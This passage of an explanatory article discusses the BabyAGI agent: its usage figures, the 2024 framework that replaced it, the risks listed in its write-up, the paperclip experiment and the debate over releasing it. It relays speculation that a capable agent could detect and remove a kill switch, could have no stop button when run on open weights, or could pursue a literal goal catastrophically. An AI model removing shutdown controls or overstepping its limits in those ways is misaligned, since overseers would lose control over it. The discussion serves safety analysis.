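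The main script also gained support for Llama, a language model from Meta, through llama.cpp, which runs the model locally. Users had to find Llama's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, for themselves. Under the README's rules, nobody could post download links in the repository, and any that appeared would be "immediately deleted". The weights had leaked, which probably explains the rule. The README still listed OpenAI and Pinecone as requirements, so running Llama locally didn't make the script independent of outside services.

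### How many people used it?

GitHub stars are the usual measure of BabyAGI's popularity. Sequoia Capital, a venture firm, reported that it had 12,000 stars in the spring of 2023, around the time Auto-GPT passed 100,000. Ecosyste.ms recorded 21,445 stars and 2,808 forks on 12 May 2025. The latest count, from the tracking site What's Trending in AI in 2026, is 22,298 stars and 2,856 forks.

More than half of the stars therefore date from the first weeks. The repository gained 853 stars but only 48 forks between the last two counts.

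These figures don't measure how many people used BabyAGI. Someone can star a repository without opening the code, or fork it without changing a line. People can also download and run a program without doing either, so there could be more or fewer users than stars. The repository has had little recent activity. SourcePulse, another tracking site, recorded 89 new stars in a 30-day period in 2026, but only one proposed code change and one reported issue.

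One user who had spent a few days with BabyAGI and Auto-GPT was surprised by how hard it was to get useful multi-step work from them. The user described this in the discussion of *Agentized LLMs will change the alignment landscape*, an essay on what such agents meant for AI safety.

VIPS's *BabyAGI (Original 2023)*, a teaching page, says the script "taught thousands of developers the shape of the pattern" and influenced CrewAI, LangGraph and early examples for OpenAI's Assistants. This may be true, but those projects could have taken a task list and a loop from Auto-GPT, LangChain's earlier agents or ordinary programming. A fork is evidence of BabyAGI's influence on Agent-LLM, but supporting the larger claim would require code history or a statement from the developers.

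### A different program under the same name

In September 2024 Nakajima moved the 2023 code to a separate repository, *babyagi_archive*, and put a new program in the main one. The *babyagi* package on Python's public package index now installs the new program. The main repository kept its stars, so most of them are for the 2023 code.

The new BabyAGI is a framework for agents that write their own tools. It stores functions (small, reusable pieces of code) in a database and records which functions depend on which others. It also stores the secret keys that functions need for outside services, logs every function call and has a web dashboard for managing all of this.

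It includes two experimental agents. The first takes a request, such as fetching a sports score and emailing it to someone, and looks for an existing function that can handle it. If there is none, the agent breaks the request into smaller functions, writes them and combines them. The second takes a description of a person and a number of tasks. Given "A sales person at an enterprise SaaS company" and the number 3, it generates three tasks such a person might want done and creates the functions they require.

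Nakajima made the change because his attempts to expand the original had convinced him to build "the simplest thing that can build itself". He still preferred simplicity but dropped the plan for a small, stable core that other people would extend. In the new README, he admitted that he had "not been great" at managing contributions.

### The risks in the write-up

The March write-up, which GPT-4 wrote from the code, lists five risks of the prototype:

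- Sensitive information could leak, since the system processes task data with GPT-4 and stores it in Pinecone.
- GPT-4 could generate biased or harmful content.
- Wrong answers or irrelevant tasks could prevent the system from doing its job.
- The system could create tasks faster than it completes them.
- GPT-4 could misjudge the importance of tasks and neglect essential ones.

As a forecast this was fairly good: LangChain's weather runs went wrong in the last three of these ways.

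The proposed remedies are weaker. To address overload, the write-up recommends sequencing tasks properly and running some in parallel. But finished tasks generate new ones, so running tasks in parallel would make a growing list grow faster. Limiting how many new tasks the agent can create would address the cause of the overload.

The write-up then describes two worst cases from debates about AI and human extinction. In the "paperclips AI apocalypse", people give an AI the goal of producing paperclips, and it becomes so good at this that it uses up all resources and eliminates humanity. In the "Squiggle Maximizer", an artificial general intelligence also eliminates humanity, by filling the universe with tiny molecular shapes that have no value to anyone.

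These scenarios are supposed to illustrate different failures. Outer alignment means giving an AI a goal that matches human values, which a literal order to make paperclips doesn't do. Inner alignment means ensuring that the AI doesn't end up pursuing some other, arbitrary goal. But in the write-up, people *program* the AI to make squiggles, which is another badly chosen goal. The paperclip scenario also fits BabyAGI better, because the user types the objective and the loop doesn't retrain the model.

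The write-up describes a smaller, more realistic danger when it applies these stories to the prototype. An agent that concentrates on one task and ignores everything else could waste resources or lose money. The write-up recommends limiting which tasks the system may create, monitoring it continuously and, above all, adding the security and safety agent from the list of future improvements.

The script Nakajima released about a week later had no such agent. The April README describes only the execution, task creation and prioritization agents, and none of their prompts includes a safety check. This mattered less for a program that could only produce text than for the versions with tools. Developers of those versions had to add their own checks.

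### The paperclip run

Nakajima tried the thought experiment himself by giving his agent the objective of making as many paperclips as possible. By his account, it began by generating security measures. When he retold the story to The Cognitive Revolution in October 2023, he described the agent's first step as "Let's first create safety protocols".

He also said that the originator of the thought experiment had responded. He presumably meant Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer and researcher known for arguing that advanced AI could kill everyone, since the write-up credits Yudkowsky with the idea. Others credit the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who used the paperclip example in a 2003 paper, and who thought of it first remains disputed. A response shows that the demonstration attracted attention, but doesn't show that it reassured anyone.

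The run is known from a single report, with no published log. If it happened as Nakajima described, it shows that GPT-4 tended to write about safety when a prompt mentioned maximizing paperclips. There are at least two possible reasons: OpenAI had trained the model to be cautious, and the model had almost certainly learned from many texts in which paperclips stand for an AI disaster. If the second is the main reason, an equally reckless objective without a famous story attached might not have produced any safety protocols.

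More evidence would have been easy to collect. A commenter on *On AutoGPT*, an essay by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, said that people were trying out Auto-GPT around the clock in its public voice chat, and that the most common trial task was "make paperclips". A few dozen saved logs would have been better evidence about the tendency than Nakajima's anecdote.

Even a reliable tendency would not have made the loop safe. Suppose the released script creates the task "Establish safety protocols" and puts it first. The execution agent writes the protocols, but the program passes on at most the finished task's name, so later prompts may mention the protocols without including them. The code also doesn't check later tasks against the protocols. It would store a warning as just another result, like the refusal in LangChain's interstellar run.

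Another commenter on *On AutoGPT* feared a similar failure in more capable agents. The agent's log would contain "loads and loads of text" about the plan being bad, but the agent would keep going because its progress check would cover only the goal.

Two readers in that discussion tested part of this fear by asking language models whether an AI told to end cancer had satisfied the request by killing all life on Earth. One asked GPT-3 four times and counted two of the answers as a technical yes. The other got four answers from GPT-4 that condemned the act but mostly conceded that it met the literal request. When he had GPT-4 reduce each answer to yes or no, all four came out as no. The first reader called this "very tentatively" good news, and the caution was warranted because each model gave only four answers and GPT-4 graded its own.

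A more practical suggestion from the same discussion was to write the limits into the objective, for example by telling the agent to make money but check with the user before doing anything that might harm people. This suits BabyAGI's design better than hoping for a safety task, because the program includes the objective in all three prompts in every cycle. The limits would still be only text, which the model could misinterpret or fail to follow. Another commenter pointed out that someone could also remove the model's cautious behavior by training it further, and Llama's leaked weights made that possible outside the large companies.

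### Runaway bills

The write-up's five risks don't include a more ordinary one that most users faced, the cost of leaving the script running unattended. At three language-model calls per cycle and one cycle a minute, a user who left it running for eight hours overnight would pay for 1,440 calls, possibly to repeat the same few tasks.

The README warned that continuous running could "result in high API usage". When Kahn raised the subject, Nakajima replied that users of any service should understand its costs, and added, "We communicate this risk clearly". The warning was clear, but the early script had no spending limit. LangChain's port offered a simple fix, an optional cap on cycles. A commenter on *On AutoGPT* proposed a better one: the agent would track its spending and check with the user before going past a set amount.

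### Should Nakajima have released it?

Oren Etzioni, the founding chief executive of the Allen Institute for AI, also considered accidental charges the most immediate risk. But he told Kahn that agents built on GPT were potentially much more powerful than language models alone, and that it was "easy to imagine scenarios where they would be difficult to control". He thought their development deserved careful assessment because the agents were a step towards systems that act on their own across the internet.

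The dangers Kahn lists include cyberattacks, fraud, automated misinformation and purchases the user never intended. These apply to agents that can run code or use websites, which the first BabyAGI script could not do. *Balancing Autonomy and Alignment* (2023), which classifies agent systems, rates both BabyAGI and Auto-GPT as highly autonomous in how they break down goals and manage actions. That is a fair description of how BabyAGI makes decisions, but a highly autonomous program can still lack the means to do harm. The risk rose when other developers connected BabyAGI's loop to tools.

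Nakajima defended openness by arguing that sharing the work in public brought out people's concerns and also countermeasures to them. The response to the essay *On AutoGPT* offers some support for this. One reader submitted code for a "kill switch" to the Auto-GPT project, and others immediately discussed how a more capable agent might notice such a switch and remove it.

Mowshowitz reached a similar conclusion, though he started out much more worried. In *AI 5 Level One Bard*, his newsletter from the week of the write-up, he called giving an AI "agency and intrinsic motivation" the worst thing anyone could work on, and responded to Nakajima's agent with "There will be an agent. There will be a goal." A week later, in *AI 6 Agents of Change*, he was sarcastic about releasing agents with arbitrary goals to everyone, but admitted he basically agreed with it. (He called the program AutoGPT,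 but his details, including a creator with a venture fund, fit Nakajima's.) He argued that if it was this easy to build an agent that could do major damage, people had better find out while the damage would be "relatively contained".

His argument depends on people learning something about later agents from the failures of early ones. Developers did learn from BabyAGI's failures about repeated tasks, missing stopping rules and invented data. They learned much less about controlling a capable agent, because the script was too weak to get out of control.

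Release is also hard to reverse. While agents ran on GPT-4, OpenAI could cut off a dangerous one by refusing its calls. A commenter on *Agentized LLMs will change the alignment landscape* worried that an agent running on an open model would have no such "stop button", and that people might recognize the danger too late. BabyAGI's support for Llama made it an early, though weak, example of such an agent.

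Still, withholding the script would probably have achieved little. Auto-GPT was already public, Nakajima's write-up explained the design, and a competent programmer could have reproduced the 105 lines in an afternoon. The stronger case for caution is that people can give such a loop a better model, access to accounts, or permission to run code.

Nakajima's current framework belongs in that category because it can write new functions and hold the keys to a user's accounts. The notice at the top of the repository says it is "not meant for production use", and the documentation warns that functions set to trigger one another could start an unintended chain of calls. Nakajima doesn't seem to have published a fuller position on safety in 2025 or 2026.
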